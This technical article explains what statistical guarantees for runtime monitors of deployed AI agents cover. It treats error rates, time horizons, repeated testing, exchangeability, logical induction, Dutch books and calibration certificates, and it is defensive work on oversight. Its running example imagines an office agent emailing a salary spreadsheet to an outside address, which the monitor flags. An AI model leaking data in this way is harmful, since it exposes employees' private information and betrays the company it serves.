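# Performance guarantees for runtime monitors of deployed AI systems over bounded horizons

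## What a runtime monitor does and what a guarantee about it can say

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the inputs, outputs or internal signals of a deployed AI system while it runs, and gives a verdict on them, usually an alarm or silence. Software teams use monitors because tests before release cannot cover everything a system will meet in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into production, when real users depend on the system. Monitors also make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often it errs and how long that error rate will hold. Statistics and machine learning offer proofs on both points, but the proofs differ considerably in what they cover, and a phrase like "5% false-alarm rate" doesn't show how.

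### One monitored run

Suppose a company uses an office agent, a language model with access to its email, calendar and files. An employee asks the agent to book a trip to Lisbon and file the receipts. The agent works in steps, such as searching for flights, opening a spreadsheet or sending an email. The steps from request to finish make up one run, which researchers often call a trajectory. After each step, a second model reads everything so far and returns a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the run will end acceptably. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score falls below a fixed threshold, say 0.2. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor of this design, in which a step can be as small as one token (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a whole reply in a conversation.

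Suppose the Lisbon run takes twelve steps. At step 7 the agent emails a salary spreadsheet to an outside address, and at step 8 the score drops from 0.85 to 0.12. The monitor's verdict is "no alarm" for the first seven steps and "alarm" at the eighth. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a sequence of zeros and ones, each depending only on what has happened so far.

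That restriction matters because the true label, whether the run was fine, usually depends on how the run ends. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, take the label from the complete run as it would have gone with no intervention. If an alarm stops the agent at step 8, nobody sees steps 9 to 12, which are part of the evidence needed to judge the alarm. Naveed and colleagues point out that true labels are often unavailable in production, even for runs that nobody stops.

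A false alarm is an alarm on a run that was fine, and a miss is a bad run with no alarm at any step. Detection delay is the time a bad run continues before the alarm, and researchers measure it in different ways. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) defines an onset for each failing run, an unknown step after which things go wrong. Counted from the onset, the delay in the Lisbon run is one step. Schirmer and colleagues divide the alarm step by the length of the run, which gives 8/12, or 67%. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on models that control robots, uses the average alarm time on failed runs. The last two measures average only over the bad runs that the monitor caught. A monitor that catches only blatant early failures will appear fast by either measure, so a delay figure means little without the miss rate.

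### Three error rates

A proof about a monitor may certify any of three quantities:

- the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm at some step, given that the run is fine;
- the miss rate, which is the probability of no alarm at any step, given that the run is bad;
- the share of wrong verdicts, which is the probability, over all runs, that the final verdict disagrees with the true label.

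Raising the threshold in the office example produces more false alarms and fewer misses. The share of wrong verdicts is an average of the two error rates, weighted by how common good and bad runs are. If one run in a hundred is bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses every bad run but is wrong on only 1% of its verdicts.

Most of the proofs for language-model monitors concern false alarms. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) turn the scores of any second model into an alarm rule with a bounded false-alarm rate. They note that a user could bound misses instead by swapping the roles of good and bad runs. Schirmer and colleagues treat that method as controlling only false alarms. They wrote that they knew of no monitoring tool for language models with a guarantee on misses, and supplied a procedure that gives one. Chen and colleagues have since proved bounds on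 both errors for the same monitor, within a fixed window of steps. The strength of their bound on misses depends on how much more often the monitor's rule fires on bad runs than on good ones. Every method depends on some difference of this kind because, as Sadhuka and colleagues observe, no test on the scores beats random guessing if good and bad runs produce the same distribution of scores.

### Four forms of guarantee

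The horizon, written $T$, is the number of steps, runs or verdicts over which a guarantee should hold. For a run that is fine, let $F_t$ be the event that its score lies below the threshold at step $t$, and let $\alpha$ be the error probability the company will tolerate, say 5%. Four statements about $F_t$ look alike but differ greatly in strength.

One fixed time:

$$P(F_t) \le \alpha \quad \text{for one } t \text{ chosen in advance.}$$

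At step 8, for example, a fine run has at most a 5% chance of a score below the threshold. Ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals give guarantees of this form.

Every time up to $T$:

$$P(F_t \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \alpha.$$

A fine run has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm at any point in its first $T$ steps. This is a bounded-horizon guarantee. The false-positive rate in *Progress Probes $P^2$* is a similar quantity, the chance that the monitor fires on a successful task before the maximum task length.

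Every time without end:

$$P(F_t \text{ for some } t \ge 1) \le \alpha.$$

A run in which nothing is wrong has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long it lasts. This is an anytime guarantee, and Kurečka and colleagues require it of every monitor they consider. The usual tools for it are e-processes and confidence sequences. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that can be read as a bettor's wealth. A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys both.

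The limit only:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} P(F_t) \le \alpha.$$

This asymptotic guarantee means that, as $t$ grows, the chance of a low score at step $t$ settles at or below 5%. It doesn't bound the chance at any particular step. A monitor could alarm on every fine run for the first million steps and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as it never did so afterwards. Bounds on regret, a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed alternative, also come in finite-horizon and asymptotic versions.

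*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) distinguishes fixed-time from anytime guarantees by where "for all $t$" appears. A fixed-time guarantee puts it outside the probability, so each step has its own 5% chance of error, and the chances accumulate. An anytime guarantee puts it inside, so a single 5% chance of error covers the whole sequence. An anytime guarantee therefore implies a bounded-horizon guarantee for every $T$, which implies a fixed-time guarantee for every step up to $T$. Neither converse holds at the same $\alpha$.

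The extra coverage makes the intervals wider. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) report that the width less than doubles compared with ordinary fixed-sample intervals, and one of their constructions stays within that factor over five orders of magnitude in time. A company that knows its horizon may want narrower intervals. The confidence horizons of Mathis and Waudby-Smith are narrower and cover only a window, from observation $m$ to observation $\Delta m$ for a chosen multiple $\Delta$. But their guarantee is asymptotic. It holds in the limit as $m$ grows, so the theorem gives no numerical error bound for a window that opens at observation 50. A buyer of a monitor therefore has to check separately whether the range of times is finite and whether the error bound holds at finite sample sizes.

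The guarantee also depends on what $T$ counts. Sadhuka and colleagues' guarantee covers every step of a run, whatever its length, but the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. If the office agent completes 1,000 fine runs a month, the company can expect up to 50 false alarms a month even when the guarantee holds.

### Why repeated looking matters

Now let the company test once a week whether the agent's error rate has risen, using that week's labelled runs and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose that nothing is wrong all year. Each week the test stays silent with probability 0.95. If the weekly tests are independent, it stays silent for all 52 weeks with probability $0.95^{52} \approx 0.07$, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

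$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

The chance exceeds one half in week 14. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a Python library that tracks the performance of AI systems, gives the general formula $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ for $t$ tests and calls repeated testing "peeking".

The 93% depends on independence. If each test reuses all the data collected so far, consecutive results resemble one another and the false alarms cluster. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints figures that the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues computed in 1969 for this case, with normally distributed data and a look after every new observation:

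| Looks at the data | False-alarm chance, independent tests | False-alarm chance, tests that reuse all earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Reuse slows the growth but doesn't stop it. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) cites the result that the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. If the company knows nothing about how its weekly tests depend on each other, a 5% weekly rate is compatible with any yearly rate from 5% to 100%.

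Medical statisticians were the first to face this problem, and they solved it for short horizons. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson showed doctors that testing accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raises the overall error rate to nearly 20%. Using a stricter cut-off of 1.07% for each test brings the overall rate back to 5%, which is a bounded-horizon guarantee with $T = 10$. Anytime methods keep the overall error rate within a chosen limit without fixing $T$ beforehand. In 1,000 simulated survey experiments with no real effect, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found that continuous checks with ordinary tests severely inflated the false positive rate, while an anytime method kept it under 5%.

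### Independent and exchangeable data

Two outcomes are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Data are exchangeable if every reordering is equally probable, so the order carries no information. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. Every order of the deck is equally probable, but an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely.

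Exchangeability allows past runs to set a threshold for future ones. Suppose the company has a calibration set of 99 past runs that its staff labelled as fine. It records the lowest score in each run and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these. If the next fine run is exchangeable with the 99, its own lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the bottom five and setting off the alarm. This holds however scores behave within a run, and it covers every step at once because it uses the run's lowest score.

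This 5% is an average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a monitor with a higher false-alarm rate. Schirmer et al. and Sadhuka et al. also offer a stricter guarantee, in which the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. Sadhuka et al.'s procedure needs at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ fine runs to do this, or 59 when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. With fewer, it sets a threshold that no run can reach, so the monitor never alarms.

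A deployed agent's runs may well be neither independent nor exchangeable. The office agent keeps notes between errands, so Tuesday's runs depend on Monday's. Dependent runs can still be exchangeable, but not if there is a systematic shift between past and future runs, as Chen and colleagues state for their own version of the assumption. Such shifts are common in deployment. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents can also drift through memory, software updates and changing workflows. It maps 262 papers on validating agents, of which only 14 deal mainly with validity over time.

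Exchangeability can also fail without any shift. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied a monitor that reads the errors of a program forecasting 96 steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so neighbouring error scores are nearly equal and their order is highly informative. In a simulation with no change to detect, the monitor's evidence crossed the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh targets, in line with a 5% bound. With overlapping targets, it crossed in 58 or 59 of 60. An office monitor that recomputes a three-month error rate every week has the same defect, since consecutive values share twelve of their thirteen weeks. Han and colleagues also found that when a system learns from the errors the monitor reads, the learning can absorb a lasting change and prevent the monitor from detecting it.

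### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its premises, including cases nobody has tried. Whether the office agent's runs meet those premises and whether the installed program matches the theorem are empirical questions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, examined a forecast monitor built on an anytime method. The monitor's working version used a sliding window of past scores and reset its evidence after each alarm, and they acknowledge that this version has no proven guarantee of its own.

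In a controlled experiment, researchers generate the data, so they know the true labels and can change one thing at a time. Han and Qu ran their monitor on artificial exchangeable scores, and at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. This rules out the worst faults in the code. It doesn't establish a very low error rate, because even 60 runs with no alarms would exclude only rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. The experiment also doesn't show whether real data resemble the artificial data.

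Replay runs a monitor over recorded behaviour. On recorded weather, traffic and electricity data, the same monitor raised alarms in 135 of 135 runs, where the guarantee would have allowed about 7. However, real recordings seldom have complete labels, and nobody had established that these streams contained no genuine change. Han and Qu found stronger evidence against the monitor in another controlled test, where they passed artificial data without drift through the whole forecasting system and saw alarms in all 60 runs. For agents, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replay because it tests different monitors on identical behaviour, without variation from the model's randomness or the agent's adaptation. But replay cannot show how an agent would respond to an alarm or how a user would reword a request that the monitor blocked.

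Field reports from live products do include those reactions, but they lack a reliable count of all harmful runs, which is the denominator of the miss rate. Staff look into alarms, so they find the false ones, but a missed run goes unnoticed unless the harm surfaces or someone audits a sample of the runs that raised no alarm by checking the verdicts against trusted labels. Naveed and colleagues note that without labels, teams fall back on drift in the inputs or predictions as a stand-in for accuracy. A falling alarm count in such a report could mean either that the agent has become safer or that the monitor's miss rate has risen.

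## Guarantees in the limit and consistency over a bounded horizon

A monitor's scores are probabilities, so one way to judge them is to let someone bet against them. If the office monitor puts the chance of harm at 10% on runs that turn out harmful a third of the time, a bettor who backs "harmful" at that price will make money. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the most ambitious guarantee against such bettors, the logical induction criterion. The criterion rules out unlimited winnings for a huge class of bettors, but only in the limit.

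### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a four-part criterion for soundly assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, a late digit of π is fixed, but someone without the time to compute it can reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7.

The first is a set of prices between 0 and 1 that a reasoner publishes each day, one for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell at the published price. A price of 30 cents therefore stands for a probability of 30%.

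The second is a process that settles questions, such as a program that searches for proofs and publishes a growing list of theorems. On any day, some ways of assigning true and false to all the sentences are still compatible with the list, and these are called the plausible worlds.

The third is a class of traders. A trader is a program that decides on day $n$ how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices so far. It must run in time polynomial in $n$, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without continuity, there might be no stable prices. For example, if a trader buys the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price, every price the reasoner could choose is a mistake.

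The last part defines exploitation. Let $V_n(w)$ be the value of a trader's holdings on day $n$ if $w$ is the true world. The trader exploits the prices if, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days,

$$\inf V_n(w) > -\infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sup V_n(w) = \infty .$$

A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

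Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion. Each day the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, then finds prices at which the large trader makes almost no profit. No single trader can profit without limit, because the large trader would then do so too.

The framework can also apply outside mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it needs only statements that are true or false and a process that gradually determines which they are, and they suggest the bits of a webcam image as an example. For the office agent, the statements could take the form "run 312 was harmful", with staff audits determining whether each is true. Garrabrant and colleagues left the extension beyond mathematics to later work, so the properties below are theorems about logic and only a model for monitors.

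Several of them would attract someone building a monitor. The price of each sentence converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If exactly one of several sentences is true, as with "harmful" and "not harmful", their prices on the same day come to sum to 1. Of the sentences priced near 80%, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the frequency settles at all. The most attractive property concerns bias. Let $p_t$ be the price of statement $t$, let $y_t$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and let weights $w_t$ between 0 and 1 pick out some group of statements, such as those about runs with an email to an outside address. Then

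$$\frac{\sum_{t \le n} w_t\,(p_t - y_t)}{\sum_{t \le n} w_t} \to 0$$

for every infinite group that an efficient program can pick out, if the answers for earlier members of the group can be worked out before the next price is due. A monitor with this property would eventually have no average bias on any efficiently recognisable kind of run, including kinds that nobody thought to test.

The guarantee that prices eventually converge sets no limit on how long they take, as the proof of convergence illustrates. Suppose the price of some sentence swings forever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who holds at most one share, buying low and selling high, gains 20 cents on each swing and so exploits the prices. The criterion therefore excludes endless swings. But it permits a million swings, because they would earn this trader only $200,000, a finite sum.

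### A billion wrong verdicts

Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both satisfy the criterion or neither does. As they put it, one can "completely ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day", and a logical inductor will still be a logical inductor.

To prove this, suppose a trader exploits the first sequence. We can write the first sequence's early prices into the trader's program as constants, so that it places the same orders against the second sequence. From the day the two sequences agree, every trade has the same value against both. The trader's fortunes against the two sequences can therefore differ only by a fixed amount from the early days, so its gain against the second sequence is also unlimited.

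The same applies to a monitor that sets one price per run. If its prices satisfy the criterion, they still satisfy it after the first billion are replaced with the worst possible ones, a probability of harm of 0 for every harmful run and 1 for every fine run, because a bettor who stakes a dollar on each of those runs can win only a billion dollars, which is finite. At 1,000 runs a month, the bad verdicts would last for more than 83,000 years. Any finite number of prices could be replaced this way, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about a monitor's verdicts by any given date.

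The individual theorems have the same gap. Garrabrant and colleagues call a probability "timely" if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a day $N$ after which the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of its target. They point out that this definition sets no limit on how large $N$ can be.

### Finitely many errors and a bounded number of errors

Learning theory has a precise way to express the difference. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, studies a learner that sees items one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and is then told the right answer. Nature has fixed the true rule $h$ beforehand, choosing it from a known class. Let $\text{err}(h,x)$ be the total number of errors the learner makes when the true rule is $h$ and the items arrive in the sequence $x$. Three guarantees are possible, from strongest to weakest:

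$$\exists m\ \forall h\ \forall x:\ \text{err}(h,x) \le m$$

$$\forall h\ \exists m\ \forall x:\ \text{err}(h,x) \le m$$

$$\forall h\ \forall x:\ \text{err}(h,x) < \infty$$

The first guarantee gives one number that covers every case and can go into a contract. The second gives a number that depends on which rule is true, which the learner doesn't know. The third ensures only that the errors will eventually stop. Lu calls it less informative because the number of errors becomes known only afterwards.

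Suppose a run is harmful exactly when the agent contacts at least $c$ outside addresses, where $c$ is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The monitor isn't given $c$, but staff correctly label each run as harmful or harmless after it ends. The monitor can classify a run as harmful if it would be harmful under most of the remaining possible values of $c$, and as harmless otherwise. Each error then rules out at least half of those values, so the monitor makes at most 10 errors, regardless of the order in which the runs arrive.

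If $c$ has no upper limit, the monitor can call every run harmful unless it has already seen a fine run with at least as many outside addresses. Each error raises the largest number known to be fine, so the monitor makes at most $c$ errors. This is always finite, but no single bound holds for every $c$, and a cleverer strategy would not provide one. Lu recalls that the best uniform bound equals the class's Littlestone dimension, the length of the longest series of questions for which every pattern of answers fits some rule in the class. With no limit on $c$, such a series can be arbitrarily long.

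Lu's main theorem is that the second guarantee is possible exactly when the class is a countable union of smaller classes, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. If the true rule belongs to the $k$th of these, with dimension $d_k$, Lu's learner makes at most $(d_k + k)^2$ errors. A buyer who knows that the true rule lies in one of the first five classes, each with dimension at most 10, can therefore rely on at most 225 errors. A buyer who doesn't know this can't calculate a number from the formula. When no rule in the class is exactly right, the learner may never stop making errors, and Lu instead bounds its regret by a quantity that grows with the square root of $T$.

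### The dispute over convergence rates

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal", and they prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. Such a function could be combined with the prices to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

That obstacle comes from mathematics, not from betting. If staff settle every question about a run within a month, the company knows when each answer will arrive and no undecidable problem prevents a rate, but the criterion still doesn't provide one.

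Critics saw this as a defect in the definition. They argued that the criterion depends only on whether a trader can win without limit, and not on how quickly prices adjust to prevent it. On any given day the algorithm has brought in only finitely many traders, so someone who cares about a particular pattern cannot tell whether the trader that would detect it has entered yet. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number, the theorems would fail, but nobody alive would see any change in its output. The critics compared this with finding the root of an equation by trying all fractions in an arbitrary order, which also converges but is useless.

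Defenders replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of limit results, and that this one proves a single algorithm can have all these properties together. They added that ordinary Bayesian learning has no uniform rate either, because its speed depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis. They also pointed out that constructions of this type satisfy a stronger, finite bound that the criterion leaves out.

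The proof for Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm bears out this last point. The algorithm numbers the traders. It gives trader $k$, when held to a maximum loss of $b$ dollars, a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the combination. The other traders can cost the combination at most $2 in total, and the prices keep the combination's gain to at most $1. So on no day can this trader's winnings exceed

$$3 \cdot 2^{\,k+b} \text{ dollars.}$$

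With a loss limit of $1, the guaranteed bound is $12 for the first trader on the list and about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ for the hundredth. These guarantees are finite, but they are useful in practice only for traders near the front of the list. Getting a usable figure therefore requires deciding which traders matter and putting them there.

### Fixing the bettors, the stake and the horizon

Suppose the monitor gives run $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being harmful, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if not. Before seeing $y_t$, a bettor chooses a stake $s_t$ between $-1$ and $1$, where a positive stake backs "harmful" and a negative stake backs the opposite. The bettor's winnings after $n$ runs are

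$$W_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\,(y_t - p_t).$$

The company now fixes a class of bettors, a maximum stake (here 1 per run), a horizon $T$ and a largest allowed win $C$. The monitor has bounded-horizon consistency if no bettor in the class has winnings above $C$ at any point up to run $T$.

"Consistency over a bounded horizon" is not a settled term. Statisticians usually call a method consistent if it converges to the truth in the limit, and Lu uses the word for the weakest of the three guarantees above. The closest published definition, in Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), limits the bettor to $k$ logically related claims, a total stake of 1 and a guaranteed profit of at most $\varepsilon$. It has no horizon because the bettor places all the bets at once. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for narrower classes of traders, such as those that run in linear time, but note that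 the resulting prices would lack some of the properties they prove.

Each bettor in the class corresponds to a specific guarantee. Suppose $T = 1{,}000$ and $C = 20$, and one bettor stakes 1 on "harmful" in every run. The bettor's winnings equal the number of harmful runs minus the number the monitor predicted, so the bound means that harmful runs never exceed the prediction by more than 20. A bettor who stakes only on runs priced below 5% gives the same bound for the runs the monitor considered safe. Unlike a guarantee in the limit, this bound counts early errors. If the first 21 runs are all harmful and the monitor prices each at 0, the first bettor wins 21 and the monitor has violated the bound.

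A bettor can win by luck even if every $p_t$ is exactly right. If the runs are also independent, the first bettor's winnings after 1,000 runs have a standard deviation of about 16 when every $p_t$ is 50%, and about 3 when every $p_t$ is 1%. The allowed win must account for this variation, and the guarantee can hold only with a stated probability. Tests based on e-processes convert such winnings into error probabilities, but they need audited outcomes.

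A second kind of bet is possible when a monitor's prices for related statements contradict one another. A bettor can then combine bets on those statements to profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book, and they call prices coherent if they allow none. Searching for Dutch books doesn't require labels or a long horizon, because the prices for a single run can be enough.

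### A Dutch book against the office monitor

Suppose the company's monitor gives these probabilities in response to four separate questions about one run: "harmful" 0.10, "not harmful" 0.85, "harmful through a data leak" 0.08, and "harmful in some other way" 0.07. The first two should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.95. The last two are exclusive and together cover every harmful run, so they should sum to the 0.10 given for "harmful", but they sum to 0.15. A bettor who can trade with these probabilities as prices makes the trades below, and the table gives the net gain on each in the three possible cases.

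| Trade | Run is fine | Data leak | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy two shares of "harmful" at 0.10 | −0.20 | +1.80 | +1.80 |
| Buy one share of "not harmful" at 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Sell one share of "data leak" at 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.92 | +0.08 |
| Sell one share of "other harm" at 0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.93 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bettor gains 10 cents in every case. Even without betting, the inconsistency affects whether the monitor raises an alarm. If the company's rule is to raise an alarm when the probability of harm reaches 0.12, the monitor raises none when the program reads the first price, but it does when the program adds the prices of the sub-cases or subtracts the price of "not harmful" from 1.

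To compare monitors, one needs a scale that doesn't grow with the size of the bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. If $b_i$ is the stake on statement $i$, $p_i$ its price, and $w_i$ is 1 when the statement is true in world $w$ and 0 otherwise, the measure is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i b_i\,(w_i - p_i).$$

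By a standard result, the measure equals the smallest change that makes the prices coherent, where the size of a change is the largest movement in any single price. The trades in the table use five shares and earn 0.02 per share. Buying one share each of "harmful" and "not harmful" earns 0.05 on two shares, or 0.025 per share. No trades earn more per share, because the prices 0.125, 0.875, 0.0675 and 0.0575 are coherent and each is within 0.025 of the original price.

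Repairing the prices also makes them slightly more accurate. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier result, shows that moving incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones, by Euclidean distance, lowers their total squared error in every possible world. For the office monitor, the nearest coherent prices are 0.13, 0.87, 0.07 and 0.06. Their squared error is lower by 0.0015 whether the run is fine, leaks data or does some other harm. For a fine run, it falls from 0.0438 to 0.0423.

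Four questions are easy to check by hand, but checking quickly gets harder as questions are added. Dragonevskiy notes that checking all bets on at most $k$ claims takes polynomial time for a fixed $k$, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of questions. A company can therefore test against a bounded class of bettors even where the full test would take too long.

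### How incoherent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar measured the incoherence of 15 language models on forecasts of share prices. They drew 100 stock-days, each a stock on a given date. For each one, they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations yield 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. Including variations, the study used 365,100 queries.

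The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, with profits of at least 0.01 on 6 of its 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.199, so on average any coherent set of probabilities would differ from its 14 by about 20 percentage points on at least one of them. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the mean squared error of their probabilities) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

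The wording of the question had a large effect on incoherence. Adding a count of past returns in each range lowered GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, but instructions on how to forecast, a news headline about the company, and questions that linked two stocks or several days all raised it. Irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. A low incoherence score for a monitor therefore applies to the prompt and questions used to measure it, and a new prompt template requires a new measurement. Forecasting share prices is also very different from judging harm, so these results show that incoherence is common but don't predict how large it would be in a monitor.

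Dragonevskiy tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using bets on two or three related claims. The models' answers were close to coherent within a single question format. But a bettor who could combine answers across formats, or bet on both a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The guaranteed profit was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model on facts where its answers were uncertain.

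Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary training can produce such gaps. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question is phrased in the first group's style. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a bettor can sell a share in the claim at 0.6, buy one at 0.4, and gain 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. A monitor built on such a model might score the same transcript differently if its layout changes.

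Contradictions can also arise over time. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) compare a model's current prediction with the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by its own forecast of that observation. In a coherent model the two are equal. Suppose the office monitor gives a run an 85% chance of ending well, but its own forecast of the next step implies an average score of 80% afterwards. By Reason and colleagues' formula, a bettor can use a gap of $D$ to force a sure loss of up to $D/(1+D)$ of the initial wealth, which here is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%. In their experiments on choosing which data to collect, this incoherence changed a substantial share of decisions for every approximate model they studied. They treat incoherence as "a warning rather than a verdict" because the harm from those changes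 depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

### What unlabelled answers can prove about calibration

A monitor is calibrated if, among the runs to which it gives a 10% chance of harm, 10% are harmful. Checking this directly requires labels for which runs were harmful, but contradictory answers from a monitor can sometimes prove that it is miscalibrated without them.

Suppose that over many runs the office monitor assigns an average probability of 0.10 to "harmful" and 0.85 to "not harmful". Let $r$ be the true share of harmful runs. The average errors on the two questions are $|0.10 - r|$ and $|0.85 - (1-r)| = |r - 0.15|$. These sum to at least 0.05 for any $r$, so we know the mean error per question is at least 0.025 without measuring $r$.

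*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) develops this argument into a general method. An imagined bettor chooses a stake for each question using only the answer to that question. Every run is then settled in the outcome that is worst for the bettor. If the average profit is still positive, the calibration error must be at least that large. Kato calls this lower bound a certificate.

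The method averages over runs because a contradiction on a single run doesn't prove miscalibration. Suppose half of all runs are harmful, and a monitor always gives "harmful" the correct probability, 1 or 0, but always gives "not harmful" a probability of 0.5. Each set of answers is calibrated on its own, even though the two probabilities sum to 0.5 or 1.5 on every run. Kato gives another example in which the average distance from coherence is 3/16 but the provable calibration error is only 1/16. An auditor who reported the distance as the error would overstate the provable error by a factor of three.

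The certificates rest on several assumptions:

- The auditor has the logical relations between the questions right, and all the questions concern the same input and the same unknown label.
- The sets of answers, one per input, are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The auditor fixes the weight of each question in advance.
- The certificate uses the answers exactly as the monitor returns them, because rounding creates what is in effect a different monitor.

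The second assumption is the hardest to meet in deployment, for the same reasons that exchangeability is doubtful. It also makes the result depend on the horizon, because an average over finitely many runs needs a margin for chance. For the office monitor, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for bounded quantities, gives a margin of about 0.039 after 1,000 runs at 95% confidence. That exceeds the estimated error of 0.025, so the certified lower bound is zero. After 10,000 runs the margin is about 0.012, and the company can certify an error of at least 0.013. Kato's method has one version for a number of runs fixed in advance and another that remains valid whenever the auditor stops, though Kato claims no rate of improvement for the second.

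In a preregistered study, Kato applied the fixed method to four predictors on two public classification data sets. One of the eight predictor-data set pairs failed a pilot criterion and was excluded. The other seven certificates were all positive, from 0.029 to 0.194, so those predictors were miscalibrated by at least these amounts, averaged over the questions asked. A certificate doesn't identify which question was at fault, and a certificate of zero means only that the test failed to refute calibration.

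### A monitor that always answers 1%

A monitor can be coherent while ignoring its input. One such monitor assigns every run a probability of 0.01 for "harmful", 0.99 for "not harmful", 0.006 for "data leak" and 0.004 for "other harm". These probabilities are coherent, so no Dutch book exists against them. They never change, so they are also coherent over time, and every label-free certificate is zero. But the monitor never raises an alarm. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

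Training for coherence can push a real model in this direction. When Dragonevskiy trained a model against an opponent that searched for Dutch books, profits from negated claims fell by two orders of magnitude, but half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration on labelled items prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model still combined near-zero incoherence with near-total confidence on most questions, which Dragonevskiy interprets as partly "confident degeneration".

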